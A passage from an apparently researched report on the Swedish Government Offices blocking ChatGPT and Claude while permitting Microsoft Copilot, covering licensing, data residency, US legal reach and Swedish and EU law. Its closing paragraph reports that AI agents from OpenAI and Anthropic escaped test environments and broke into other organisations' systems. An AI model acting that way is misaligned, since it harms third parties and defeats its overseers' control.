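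The filter doesn't cover private phones or home computers, and it misses any address that is not on its list. New AI services appear all the time. Staff at the Transport Administration had used ten tools, so a list of only the best-known names would leave gaps. Many ordinary websites, such as translation sites and PDF tools, now have AI built in too, and an employer may not want to block them all.

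A block makes unapproved use less convenient. An official who wants to put a forty-page document into a chatbot on a private phone has to photograph the pages or send the file to a private account. Most people would probably notice then that they were doing something their employer did not want. But a short question, which can also be sensitive, is easy to type on a phone.

There is little good evidence on whether bans reduce unapproved use or move it elsewhere. An employer's filter log can't show which happens, because visits to ChatGPT from work computers will fall whether staff stop using it or switch to their phones. TechRadar's *Microsoft is struggling to sell Copilot to corporations*, which retells a Bloomberg report from 2025, gives one reason to expect some switching. Some companies that had paid for Copilot struggled to get employees to use it because the employees preferred ChatGPT.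 The article covers preferences, not bans, and both products have changed a great deal since. An anonymous staff survey before and after the block would be much better evidence, but the reports on the Swedish decision do not mention one.

### Licences and the cost of a second supplier

Copilot also has a commercial advantage because Microsoft customers can often get it without choosing a new supplier. The anonymous provider told the regulator that Microsoft includes Copilot Chat at no extra cost with the vast majority of its Microsoft 365 and Office 365 licences for large organisations. The provider believes this makes Copilot look like the default AI tool at work and leads customers towards the paid version. Fortune reported that in March 2026 Microsoft announced a software bundle for businesses that includes its AI products.

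An authority with such licences pays almost nothing for Copilot Chat, though it still has to assess and configure it. To use ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise, it would have to sign a new contract, pay a licence fee for each user and review a supplier it may never have used. An authority can justify this if the second tool is clearly better for its work, but staff preference alone may not be enough.

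Leaving Microsoft altogether would be much harder. The provider lists the usual obstacles, including staff training, file formats, and links to login and security systems, and says that Microsoft's agreements with public bodies typically run for at least three years. But the Government Offices could offer ChatGPT without replacing Word and Outlook. They would only have to pay for a second AI tool and maintain it. The difficulty of switching is therefore a better explanation for an authority staying with Microsoft 365 than for its having no agreement with OpenAI.

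The European Commission examined a similar situation, in which Microsoft had sold Teams, its program for chat and video meetings, together with its office software. The Commission closed the case in September 2025 by making Microsoft's promised changes binding. In the passages that the anonymous provider quotes, the Commission found that most customers settle on one product over time, and that they were likely to choose Teams because it was already installed and seemed free. Copilot Chat is in much the same position, although the Teams decision does not settle whether Microsoft's treatment of Copilot is lawful.

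### The British inquiry into Microsoft's business software

The most relevant competition case is the investigation that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened in May 2026 into Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Word, Teams and Copilot. The CMA asked customers and rivals whether bundling, default settings or poor connections between products were limiting their choices.

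On 16 October, ten days before the Swedish block took effect, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status". The CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets* explains that this label is for the very largest digital companies and lets the regulator set rules for their conduct. The label alone would not mean that Microsoft had broken the law, or force the company to separate Copilot from its other products.

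Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reports that the CMA attributes Microsoft's strength partly to barriers to switching, including its commercial practices and the way its products work together. The CMA has not reached a conclusion on AI. It plans to investigate further whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other suppliers compete with Copilot on equal terms.

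The consultation has closed. The CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026, updated 2 December). Any rules for Copilot would come after that. They would not bind Microsoft in Sweden, although Microsoft could decide to make the same changes elsewhere.

The CMA is running a separate consumer inquiry into whether Microsoft obscured a cheaper plan when it added Copilot and raised prices (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The inquiry covers the Personal and Family subscriptions, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, so it has no direct bearing on what governments buy.

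### What is known about the Government Offices' own systems

Very little is public about which Microsoft products the Government Offices use. The news reports do not give the type or number of licences, the price, or the length of any agreement. If staff use Copilot with work accounts, as seems likely, the Offices must have at least some user accounts in Microsoft's cloud.

It is harder to tell whether the ministries' emails and documents are on Microsoft's servers too. Some organisations keep some of their sensitive information on their own servers, and Microsoft 365 Copilot cannot search mailboxes hosted there. If the Offices do this, they get much less from the paid version than a company that has moved everything to Microsoft.

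Integration with Microsoft's systems is a plausible reason for the choice, but it is not the stated one. Wettercrantz's notice, as TT quotes it, is about missing agreements and does not mention convenience, cost or existing licences. The two explanations are compatible, because an authority that has used Microsoft's software for years will already have an agreement it can extend to Copilot, while it has to negotiate with OpenAI or Anthropic from scratch. This may be part of the reason why Copilot had an agreement and the blocked services did not.

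## Where prompts and files are stored and processed

The agreement that covers Copilot also includes promises about where data is stored and processed. These are relevant to a concern PCWPlus added to the official reason. It wrote that staff might send text to servers outside the EU, where the state has too little control over them.

The question of where data is located covers storage, processing and legal jurisdiction. A supplier may store a conversation in one place, so that the user can return to it, and run the model in another. The model reads the prompt and writes an answer in a step called inference. The supplier must also obey the law of its home country, which may require it to hand over data it keeps abroad. An American supplier could store everything in Ireland and run the model in Texas, or do both in Ireland and still receive an order from an American court.

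### The EU Data Boundary

Microsoft's main promise to European customers about storage and inference is the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft's *Overview of the EU Data Boundary* defines it as the area where the company has committed to store and process data for its business services, including Microsoft 365. It covers the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Sweden is one of the countries where Microsoft has, or plans to have, data centres for the boundary.

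A Microsoft 365 customer that signed up in one of these countries gets the commitment automatically, unless it has bought Multi-Geo, an add-on for keeping data in several parts of the world. The Boundary is a promise by Microsoft, not a law, and an organisation can stay inside it and still break the GDPR.

Microsoft built the Boundary in stages, starting in January 2023 with customers' own content, such as emails and documents. In January 2024 Microsoft added the personal data in its system logs, where it replaces names with codes, and in February 2025 it added the material that customers send to technical support. ITPro's *Microsoft’s EU data boundary project crosses the finish line* treated this last stage as the completion of the project, although some data could still leave the Boundary.

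Microsoft promises only to store support material in Europe, so a specialist elsewhere may still work on it. Teams around the world also run Microsoft's cloud, and the company counts their remote access to European systems among the continuing data transfers. It may also send some data abroad when a security threat needs a coordinated global response. These exceptions apply to Microsoft's cloud services in general, so an authority that already uses those services for email has presumably accepted them.

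Copilot adds its own exceptions, and officials are most likely to trigger the one for web search. Microsoft explains in its guide for administrators that neither the EU Data Boundary nor the data processing agreement applies to the short queries Copilot sends to Bing. Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, which are binding, exclude any use of Bing within another product from the data processing agreement. Microsoft does promise to treat Copilot's queries as confidential, not to share them with advertisers, and not to train foundation models on them.

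Web search is normally on, but administrators can turn it off, either entirely or only for the paid Copilot's work with internal material. The second option would suit a ministry that wants its staff to find current news but doesn't want the subject of a draft to end up in a search query. However, it leaves search on in Copilot Chat, where an official can still paste in the draft.

### Flex routing at peak load

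With flex routing, Microsoft may run the model in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand in Europe is high. The whole prompt can then leave Europe, not just a few search words. The setting covers both Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

Microsoft encrypts the data in transit and still stores it inside the Boundary, apart from limited log data in which codes replace names. But the text must be decrypted before the model can process it. If the official at the Ministry of Finance asked Copilot to summarize the budget memo on a busy morning, the memo's contents could be in the memory of a computer in Virginia while the model wrote the summary. The processing might take only a few seconds, and the chat history would then be stored in Europe.

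Flex routing is on by default for tenants created after 25 March 2026. For older tenants, Microsoft refers customers to the individual notices it sent them. In one such notice, reproduced in itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*, Microsoft said it had already switched the setting on and that routing would change on 17 April. The Government Offices' tenant was probably created before March 2026, so its default depends on which notice they received.

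Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) explains that administrators can turn it off with a single setting in the administration centre, which keeps all inference inside the Boundary even at peak load. The article advises them to check the current setting first. Whether officials' Copilot prompts always stay in Europe therefore depends partly on a choice that the Government Offices have not made public.

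In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced "end-to-end AI data-processing in Europe" as part of the Boundary, but flex routing took effect about five months later. Most entries in Microsoft's change log from 2023 to 2025 record exceptions that the company had removed, but in 2026 it added one for Anthropic's models on 7 January and one for Copilot on 3 April. An authority that approved Copilot in late 2025 and then ignored the notices could have been relying on an outdated risk assessment.

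### Processing inside Sweden

In some countries, including Sweden, Microsoft promises to store the content of customers' Copilot conversations within the country if certain conditions are met.

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that customers in 15 countries would be able to have their Copilot conversations processed in their own country. Australia, India, Japan and the United Kingdom were to get the option by the end of 2025, and Sweden was among eleven countries due to follow in 2026. It is unclear whether the option had become available in Sweden by early December 2026, so it may have played no part in the October decision.

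The GDPR treats servers in Sweden and Ireland the same, so the option of using servers in Sweden would change little in data protection law. It also would not change who owns the servers. It could matter more to a government thinking about a crisis in which cables are cut or neighbouring countries need the capacity themselves.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's models inside Copilot

Copilot runs mainly on models from OpenAI, one of the two companies whose chatbots the Government Offices blocked. Microsoft operates these models itself, so prompts they answer in Copilot go to Microsoft, not OpenAI. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes the same arrangement for OpenAI's models in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where the text stays within Microsoft's systems and customers can choose processing in the EU.

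Anthropic's Claude models are optional in Copilot, and Microsoft handles them differently. Customers who wanted to use them had to accept separate terms from Anthropic until 7 January 2026, when Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor. Microsoft's own terms and data processing agreement now cover the use of Claude in Copilot. Microsoft assesses a subprocessor's security and privacy controls before accepting it, and its contract forbids the subprocessor to use customers' data for anything except the service.

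In the paid Copilot, Claude can write reports in Researcher, edit spreadsheets in Excel, and carry out tasks across email, calendars and files in Copilot Cowork.

When Copilot uses Claude, the processing takes place outside the EU Data Boundary. The data leaves Microsoft's Azure cloud for Anthropic's data centres, which are mainly in the United States, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's contract covers Claude but does not promise European customers that Claude will run in Europe. Microsoft leaves Anthropic's models off by default in the EU, the EFTA countries and the United Kingdom, so an administrator has to turn them on. The Spanish IT company Everywan found both this default and the exclusion from the EU Data Boundary in Microsoft's text of 22 July 2026 (*Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*).

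Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow, has a separate setting, which makes this harder to check. The setting is on by default for European tenants created after 25 March 2026, but Microsoft also states that Claude is unavailable if the customer has not enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor. Everywan concludes that the subprocessor setting seems to control the separate one. That is the natural reading, but an administrator who wants to keep documents in Europe would do well to check both.

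Previews of two of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are off by default everywhere. According to Everywan, if an administrator enables them, Anthropic processes the text as an independent processor outside the customer's agreement with Microsoft, and Anthropic's own retention rules apply. An authority with a single Copilot subscription can therefore be subject to both Microsoft's and Anthropic's terms.

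Officials at the Government Offices can't open the Claude website, but they might still get answers from Claude through Copilot if administrators have allowed it. Whether they have is not publicly known. With the main switch on, Microsoft's agreement would cover the text officials enter, which would answer the objection in Wettercrantz's notice, but the text would probably still go to the United States.

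### European options from OpenAI and Anthropic

Since February 2025, OpenAI has let new ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu customers store their conversations and uploaded files in Europe. At first, it did not promise these customers that inference (running the models) would also take place there. It added that option for eligible customers in January 2026, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). OpenAI does not list private ChatGPT accounts among the plans with a European option.

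OpenAI also sells access to its models through an API, an interface that other companies' programs can use. If eligible customers set up a European project in the API, OpenAI handles that project's requests in Europe and does not store the prompts or answers.

Anthropic offers fewer choices of location when customers buy from it directly. Anthropic's *Data residency*, which describes its API as of November 2026, lists the United States as the only storage location. Customers can have the models run only in the United States or wherever Anthropic has capacity, but they can't choose Europe. In June, the German law firm Heuking reached a similar conclusion about Claude's business plans. Its *Anthropic Claude in the Enterprise* (2026) notes that Anthropic has no European cloud of its own.

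A European customer can get Claude from a European data centre through another American company. Amazon runs Claude itself in Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, and is the only processor. According to Amazon, Anthropic has no access to the systems on which the models run. The customer can choose a region such as Frankfurt. Google sells Claude in a similar way, but the customer must select a regional address because Google makes no promise about location for the global one.

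"Claude Platform on AWS" also comes through Amazon, but Anthropic runs the models, and Heuking found that the product had no option to keep data in the EU at launch. A purchasing officer who asked only for "Claude through Amazon" could end up with either product.

Microsoft also offers Claude through its developer platform, Foundry. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* listed Foundry in Europe as "Coming soon", while Amazon and Google already had a European option. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who wrote that the Claude models in Foundry had a Swedish address but that inference could take place anywhere. Another Reddit user said that a client, a large Dutch bank, refused to use Claude through Foundry for this reason.

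The options differ most in where the model runs:

| Service | Where the supplier stores conversations | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot with OpenAI's models | EU or EFTA; in Sweden under certain conditions | EU or EFTA; also the US, Canada or Australia if flex routing is on |
| Copilot with Claude | Chat history in Microsoft 365 | Outside the EU Data Boundary, mainly in the US |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Europe, for new workspaces that choose it | Europe, for eligible customers that choose it |
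| OpenAI's API, European project | No storage of prompts or answers | Europe |
| Anthropic's own API | US | US or anywhere with capacity |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, European region | Europe | Europe |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | European option "Coming soon" | US or worldwide |

A public body can use these routes in practice. According to Anthropic, the European Parliament used Claude through Amazon Bedrock to make 2.1 million archive documents easier to search. Archives are less sensitive than unfinished budget proposals, but the Parliament is a large public institution that found an acceptable way to use Claude.

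Amazon and Google sell the model without the Claude website that staff know, so an authority has to build or buy a chat interface. Some staff at the Government Offices use one such interface, Intric. The choice of models can also be narrower. Anthropic lists Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 for regional use, but not Fable or Mythos.

### The reach of American law

Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google all have their headquarters in the United States. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores the data abroad. The law grew out of a dispute between Microsoft and the US government over emails stored in Ireland.

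Under the Act, American officials need a legal instrument such as a warrant to obtain data from European servers, and the provider can challenge it in court. But storing data in Europe is not a defence in itself, and a contract with an Irish subsidiary does not help much if the American parent controls the data.

Heuking also mentions section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies require American providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners abroad for intelligence purposes. This may be the more relevant of the two laws for the Government Offices, because an intelligence service could well want to know Sweden's position before a trade negotiation, while an American prosecutor would probably have little interest in a memo about a Swedish agency's grant.

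The EU-US Data Privacy Framework covers only the transfer of personal data to the United States. The European Commission decided in 2023 that American companies certified under it protect such data well enough, so European organisations can send them personal data without a further legal safeguard. The framework depends on a court where Europeans can complain and on limits the US government placed on its intelligence agencies.

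Microsoft and Amazon have certified under the framework. Anthropic had not when Heuking checked in June 2026. It relies instead on standard contractual clauses, which are terms approved by the Commission that bind the recipient to European standards. A customer that uses them must also assess whether the receiving country's law undermines the protection. This requirement adds work for an authority that buys directly from Anthropic but does not prohibit the purchase. The American limits on surveillance also apply to data sent under the clauses.

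The framework has been legally uncertain from the start because the EU's Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors, in 2015 and 2020. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new one. The court dismissed the case in September 2025, and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court had judged the framework by the situation in 2023, so it did not have to decide how the framework was affected in January 2025, when the Trump administration removed several members of an American privacy oversight board that has a role in it. In June 2026 Heuking still treated certification as a valid basis for transfers.

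If the framework were annulled, Microsoft would lose its easier legal route and have to rely on contractual clauses, as Anthropic does. Even if the framework survives every challenge, it only allows a European authority to send personal data to an American company. Under the CLOUD Act, an American court could still order that company to disclose the data.

### Microsoft's testimony in the French Senate

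On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

Many critics of American cloud services have since quoted the first part of the answer, often without the second, but both parts matter. Carniaux described a legal duty that any American supplier, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would have to acknowledge. The record he cited is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders cannot fully check it because American law can forbid a company to reveal certain orders.

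Microsoft defended itself in the Senate by saying that it examines each request, resists those without a proper legal basis and tries to send the authorities to the customer. These steps can stop a broad or careless request, but not a valid order that survives a challenge.

Later that month the company announced new controls for European customers. One of them, Data Guardian, addresses the remote access that the EU Data Boundary allows. Technology Magazine (2025) describes it as a commitment that only Microsoft staff living in Europe will control remote access to the systems that hold European data. An engineer in Seattle who had to repair such a system would need approval from a colleague in Europe, who would also monitor the work.

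Data Guardian makes it harder for an engineer abroad to read data unnoticed. It offers less protection against a court order addressed to the parent company, since the European staff work for the same group. Encryption would be a stronger obstacle if the customer kept the only key, because Microsoft could not hand over readable files. But Copilot would then be unable to summarise them.

Microsoft's November 2025 announcement also included the general release of Microsoft 365 Local, which lets organisations run Microsoft's email and document software on servers they control, and a version of its cloud platform that can work without a connection to Microsoft. An authority that moved its mail to such a system would be better protected against orders from American authorities, but it would lose much of what the paid Copilot can do.

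### Copilot and the blocked services compared

Copilot does give an employer more control over location than the accounts staff had probably been using. Without an agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic, an employer cannot choose where either company stores an employee's private chats or runs the models. With Copilot, it can keep storage and processing in Europe if it turns off flex routing, leaves Claude off and deals with web search.

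Copilot also has an advantage over Claude bought directly from Anthropic, which has no European option. Its advantage here is small over ChatGPT Enterprise for a customer that qualifies for European inference, and it has none over Claude in a European region of Amazon's or Google's cloud. If the Government Offices had wanted only to keep prompts in Europe, they could have looked for a suitable version of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

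Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are all subject to American jurisdiction, so a government that blocked ChatGPT and Claude for fear of American court orders would have had to block Copilot too. Microsoft may have more lawyers and more experience of resisting such orders, which could help it defend a customer's data, but all three companies must obey an order that stands.

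## What Swedish and EU law require of each tool

Swedish and EU rules cover the information an official enters into a chatbot, the supplier's task and the security around both. They don't list which chatbots public bodies may use. Pasting a particular memo into a private ChatGPT account can be unlawful, but the same legal questions would often arise with Copilot.

### When entering text counts as disclosure

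Sweden gives the public a broad right to see official documents. The Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act sets out the exceptions, and officials may not disclose information covered by those exceptions to outsiders, including companies, unless the law allows it.

For years, Swedish authorities were unsure whether using a cloud service counted as disclosure. In its 2023 bill *Sekretessgenombrott vid utlämnande för teknisk bearbetning eller teknisk lagring av uppgifter*, the government took the view that an authority discloses secret information by making it available to a supplier, unless it is encrypted so well that the supplier cannot read it. An official inquiry in 2021 had been stricter, counting even encrypted information as disclosed.

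The exception for encryption does not cover chatbots, because the model can only answer if the text is unencrypted. An official who enters secret information into ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot therefore discloses it to the supplier and needs a legal basis for doing so.

Many of Sweden's ordinary secrecy rules protect information only if disclosing it would cause harm, so an authority can sometimes conclude that a supplier may see it. Other rules are absolute and require a specific exception. Authorities found these rules hard to apply to whole IT systems, since nobody can check every future email in advance. The Swedish government acknowledged that a few secret items that an authority could not separate from the rest might prevent it from using an otherwise lawful and suitable service.

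### The exception for technical processing and storage

Parliament dealt with this problem by adding section 2 a to chapter 10 of the act. The provision took effect on 1 July 2023, and the official statute book contains its text (Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i offentlighets- och sekretesslagen (2009:400)* (2023)). An authority may give secret information to a company or another authority if:

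- the recipient handles it on the authority's behalf
- the recipient's task is only to process or store it technically
- disclosure is not unsuitable in the circumstances

A private ChatGPT or Claude account does not meet the exception's first condition, because the Government Offices have not given OpenAI or Anthropic any task. This is the part of Swedish law closest to the reason Wettercrantz gave for the block. Without an agreement, the Government Offices can hardly rely on the exception, however well the supplier protects the text. ChatGPT Enterprise would meet the first condition, as Copilot with a work account does.

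It is harder to say whether a chatbot only processes text "technically". The bill's examples include running and configuring a service, testing it, making backups and providing support. The supplier's staff may see readable information if their work requires it. None of the examples resembles using a model to rewrite a memo.

There are reasonable arguments for and against applying the exception to chatbots. The government expected the range of technical measures to change as technology developed, and a chatbot handles text automatically on the customer's instructions. But the government also wrote that the exception was for outsourcing IT operations and did not extend to every service with a digital element, and a company whose chatbot drafts a ministry's summaries arguably does more than operate its IT.

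The Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency thought the law's wording was too narrow. Microsoft's Swedish company, Amazon Web Services and the data protection authority asked for a clearer definition. The government kept the wording because other Swedish laws already used it. The resulting uncertainty affects Copilot as much as the business versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

A supplier that uses the text for its own purposes has a weaker legal case. Training a model for other customers would be hard to describe as technical processing on the authority's behalf. Copilot's web searches also fit that description poorly because Microsoft is a controller for them, which gives a ministry another reason to turn them off.

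The suitability test gives an authority the most room for judgement. According to Regeringen, the authority should consider how sensitive the information is, how much of it the supplier will receive, the supplier's security and business model, and any contract terms that could cause the authority to lose control of the information. Other factors are location, subcontractors and the risk of storing the information alongside other customers' information. The international security situation can also count, so a service that was suitable one year may be unsuitable the next, even if the product has not changed.

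These factors could lead to different conclusions about two versions of the same tool. Copilot running on OpenAI's models inside the EU Data Boundary is easier to defend than Copilot sending the same text to Anthropic in the United States. A supplier also cannot rely on section 2 a to pass secret information to a subcontractor. The authority has to consider the supplier and all its subcontractors before it discloses anything.

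A Swedish law from 2020 complements Section 2 a by placing a duty of confidentiality on people who work for a supplier that technically processes or stores an authority's information. Since July 2023, this duty has overridden the usual right to give information to the media for publication, so a supplier's employee who leaked a draft bill to a newspaper could be committing a crime. The duty applies only to work assigned by the authority, so it would not cover an OpenAI employee who read the same draft in an official's private account.

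The Police Authority and the Prosecution Authority opposed the exception, and the Prosecution Authority wanted authorities to improve their information security first. The government decided against excluding particular kinds of secret information and left the assessment to each authority.

### Information that affects national security

The rules are much stricter for information that concerns Sweden's security. The Protective Security Act applies to anyone who carries out such work, even if it is only a small part of what they do. As Svensk författningssamling's *Säkerhetsskyddslag* (2018) sets out, an authority places the information in one of four classes according to the damage that disclosure could cause:

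| Class | Possible damage to Sweden's security |
|---|---|
| *Begränsat hemlig* (restricted) | Only slight |
| *Konfidentiell* (confidential) | Not insignificant |
| *Hemlig* (secret) | Serious |
| *Kvalificerat hemlig* (top secret) | Exceptionally serious |

Some of the information the Government Offices handle, such as parts of Sweden's defence planning, must fall into these classes. Under the 2021 wording of the ordinance that supplements the act, the Offices must assess what protection an IT system needs and formally approve the system before they use it for security-sensitive work (Svensk författningssamling's *Säkerhetsskyddsförordning* (2021)). If the system is outside their control, the ordinance also requires them to make sure that it protects classified information well enough, and to encrypt the information sent to it with a method that the Armed Forces have approved.

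Approved encryption would protect the text only until it reached the chatbot. After that, the supplier's systems would have to protect it well enough. The ordinance would also require anyone who could see the text to have passed a security assessment, know enough about protective security and need the information for their work.

If a purchase involves information classed as confidential or higher, the authority must also sign a special security agreement with the supplier and check that the supplier follows it. This agreement is separate from a data processing agreement. An ordinary subscription to Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude is unlikely to meet all these requirements, so officials should not enter classified information into any of them without special arrangements. No published account of the October decision suggests that the Offices cleared Copilot for such information.

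The Offices have fewer outside checks than most authorities. Other authorities must consult the Security Police, or in some cases the Armed Forces, in writing before using a system for information in the confidential class or higher. The 2021 list of rules for the Government Offices omits this duty and the act's chapter on supervision, which lawmakers amended in 2026 (Svensk författningssamling (2026)). If the list has not changed, the Offices largely judge their own arrangements, which makes the secrecy around Copilot's safeguards harder for outsiders to accept.

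### The Cybersecurity Act does not apply

Sweden's new Cybersecurity Act looks like an obvious legal basis for the block. It took effect on 15 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity Act (2025:1506) enters into force*) and implements the EU's NIS 2 directive. According to the bill behind the act, Regeringen's *Ett starkt skydd för nätverks- och informationssystem* (2025), the directive aims for a high common level of cybersecurity in the EU.

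But chapter 1, section 14 of Svensk författningssamling's *Cybersäkerhetslag* (2025) exempts the Government Offices by name. It also exempts the cabinet, Sweden's missions abroad, the courts and the authorities under parliament. The exemption is unrelated to the chatbot decision, since an official inquiry, SOU (2024), proposed it two years before that decision.

The act does apply to municipalities, regions and many state authorities. They must analyse risks, control access to their systems and consider security in their supply chains, which would include the supplier of a chatbot. After a significant incident, they have 24 hours to alert the responsible authority and normally 72 hours to file a fuller notification. The final report is due within a month of that notification, unless the incident is ongoing.

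The Tax Agency probably has to meet these requirements, so the act may have influenced the agency's own decision to block chatbots. The Government Offices could follow the same practices voluntarily, but the act did not require them to block anything.

### The government's own advice

In May 2026, five months before the block, the Ministry of Finance (Finansdepartementet) published *En molnpolicy för Sverige*, a cloud policy intended to support state authorities, municipalities and regions. The policy neither approves nor bans particular products. It leaves the decision to each public body, which must make its own assessment and is responsible for its own use of cloud services.

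Public bodies may continue to use leading products from companies outside the EU, including American ones, if these meet the needs of the work. The ministry warns that some countries can require their companies to hand over data stored abroad, and asks public bodies to take this into account when they buy services. It describes control over data as a matter of degree, with the strictest requirements for the most sensitive information and most critical functions.

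Under this approach, a public body could reasonably allow Copilot or ChatGPT Enterprise for routine letters and forbid both for negotiating positions. The policy also advises public bodies to have contract terms that let them leave a supplier and to find out how data moves through the whole supply chain, but a private account gives the employer neither those terms nor that information.

The Agency for Digital Government (Digg) and the data protection authority, IMY, issued joint guidelines on generative AI for the public sector in January 2025. The guidelines are advisory and do not certify products, so an authority that follows them still has to decide which tool its staff may use for which information.

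Swedish authorities had been warning their staff about chatbots since at least May 2023, when eSam, through which they cooperate on digital matters, collected the advice that several of them had given (eSam's *Råd vid intern kommunikation om användning av AI-baserade chattbotar* (2023)). The advice was that typing something into a chatbot meant disclosing it, and that the rules for other cloud services also applied to chatbots. Staff should not enter personal data, secret information, passwords or anything else unsuitable for the authority's public website.

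eSam also pointed out that harmless questions can reveal something when put together. If several officials at the Ministry of Finance ask about closing regional offices, for example, their questions may reveal a plan even though none of them has pasted in a document.

The memo's examples of freely available chatbots were ChatGPT and Bing. Microsoft later renamed its Bing chatbot Copilot, so the early Swedish warnings covered a forerunner of the tool that the Government Offices now allow. The advice predates ChatGPT Enterprise and the general release of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its statement that chatbots learn from what users enter is too broad for today's business versions, but its point about disclosure still holds.

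### The Tax Agency's study of Microsoft 365

The Tax Agency's assessment of Teams is the best worked example of a Swedish authority applying these rules to Microsoft. In 2021 the Tax Agency and the Enforcement Authority decided not to replace Skype with Teams. The Tax Agency did not think the law allowed it to use Teams in the way it needed. A joint working group reconsidered the question after the EU approved a new framework for data transfers to the United States and Sweden introduced section 2 a.

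The group studied Teams, Microsoft's office programs and Entra ID, which manages users' accounts and access. It assumed a minimal set-up that limited which functions were active and what data went to Microsoft. Skatteverket's *Inledande utredning avseende Microsoft 365* (2024) reports the preliminary conclusion that there was no legal, security or functional obstacle to using the three products.

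The group warned against using this finding to justify services or functions outside the study. The study did not cover Copilot.

The warning matters because the group proposed to protect the information partly with end-to-end encryption in Teams, which lets the participants read a conversation but not Microsoft. Copilot cannot work with content encrypted this way, so an authority that treated the study as approval of Microsoft in general would lose one of the study's main safeguards.

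The same applies to the group's view of American law. It thought that US authorities might still obtain data from Microsoft, but that the GDPR did not require a supplier to rule this out. The group expected to manage the risk through encryption, careful settings and instructions to staff, so that Microsoft could not read secret or sensitive personal information. With Copilot, an authority would have to rely more on its settings and on what staff choose to enter.

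Skatteverket also raised a problem about public access to documents. Drafts and internal messages are often not official documents, so the public has no right to see them. They can keep that status if a supplier only provides technical processing or storage. But if Microsoft used them for its own purposes, the agency would probably have "dispatched" them in the legal sense, which would make them official documents.

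The study did not discuss chatbots, but if the same reasoning applies to them, an official who pastes a draft bill into a private ChatGPT account could turn it into an official document, particularly if OpenAI is allowed to train on the text. Journalists could then request the draft, although the Government Offices might still refuse on grounds of secrecy.

The working group left several questions open, including whether the Tax Agency could tell Microsoft to change how long it kept certain logs. Microsoft's default settings determined those periods, even though Swedish archive law made the agency responsible for the logs. Because cloud products change continually, often every month, the group also wanted a new analysis for each added function. Flex routing, which Microsoft introduced for Copilot two years later, is an example of a change that would need one.

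Before writing its memo, the group met other authorities, banks and organisations. Some had gone ahead with Microsoft 365, but all of those limited how staff could use it and what data they could enter. The Government Offices likewise assessed Copilot's risks and added extra safeguards, rather than assuming it was safe because Microsoft makes it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act does not distinguish the permitted tool from the blocked ones either. It has rules for companies that supply AI models, companies that build products with them and organisations that use those products.

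A company that offers a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, must document it and give other companies the information they need to build on it. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

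OpenAI has these duties for its GPT models whether people use them through ChatGPT or Copilot. Anthropic has the same duties for its Claude models, including when they run inside Copilot. Microsoft is responsible for Copilot as a product. All three companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

A public body's duties depend mainly on what it uses the tool for. The act treats some uses as high-risk, including sorting job applications and deciding who can receive certain public benefits. Organisations that use AI in these ways will need to provide human oversight, follow the supplier's instructions and keep logs. Public bodies will often also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters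 Into Force* (2026).

Summarising a memo is not normally a high-risk use. But if the Government Offices started using a general chatbot such as Copilot or ChatGPT to rank job applicants, they could take on the duties of a supplier of a high-risk system, because they would have given the tool a new purpose.

A lighter duty applies to authorities that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest. They must disclose that AI wrote the text unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception would normally cover a press release that an official has checked and a ministry takes responsibility for.

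None of these rules gives Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude an official approval. High-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment before they reach the market, often carried out by the supplier itself, but general-purpose chatbots do not need one. A supplier can promise that its chatbot complies with the AI Act, but there is no EU licence it could show a customer. The Government Offices approved Copilot as an employer deciding which tools its own staff may use.

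### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their suppliers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first companies to attract its attention. Both had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which it had told its models they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

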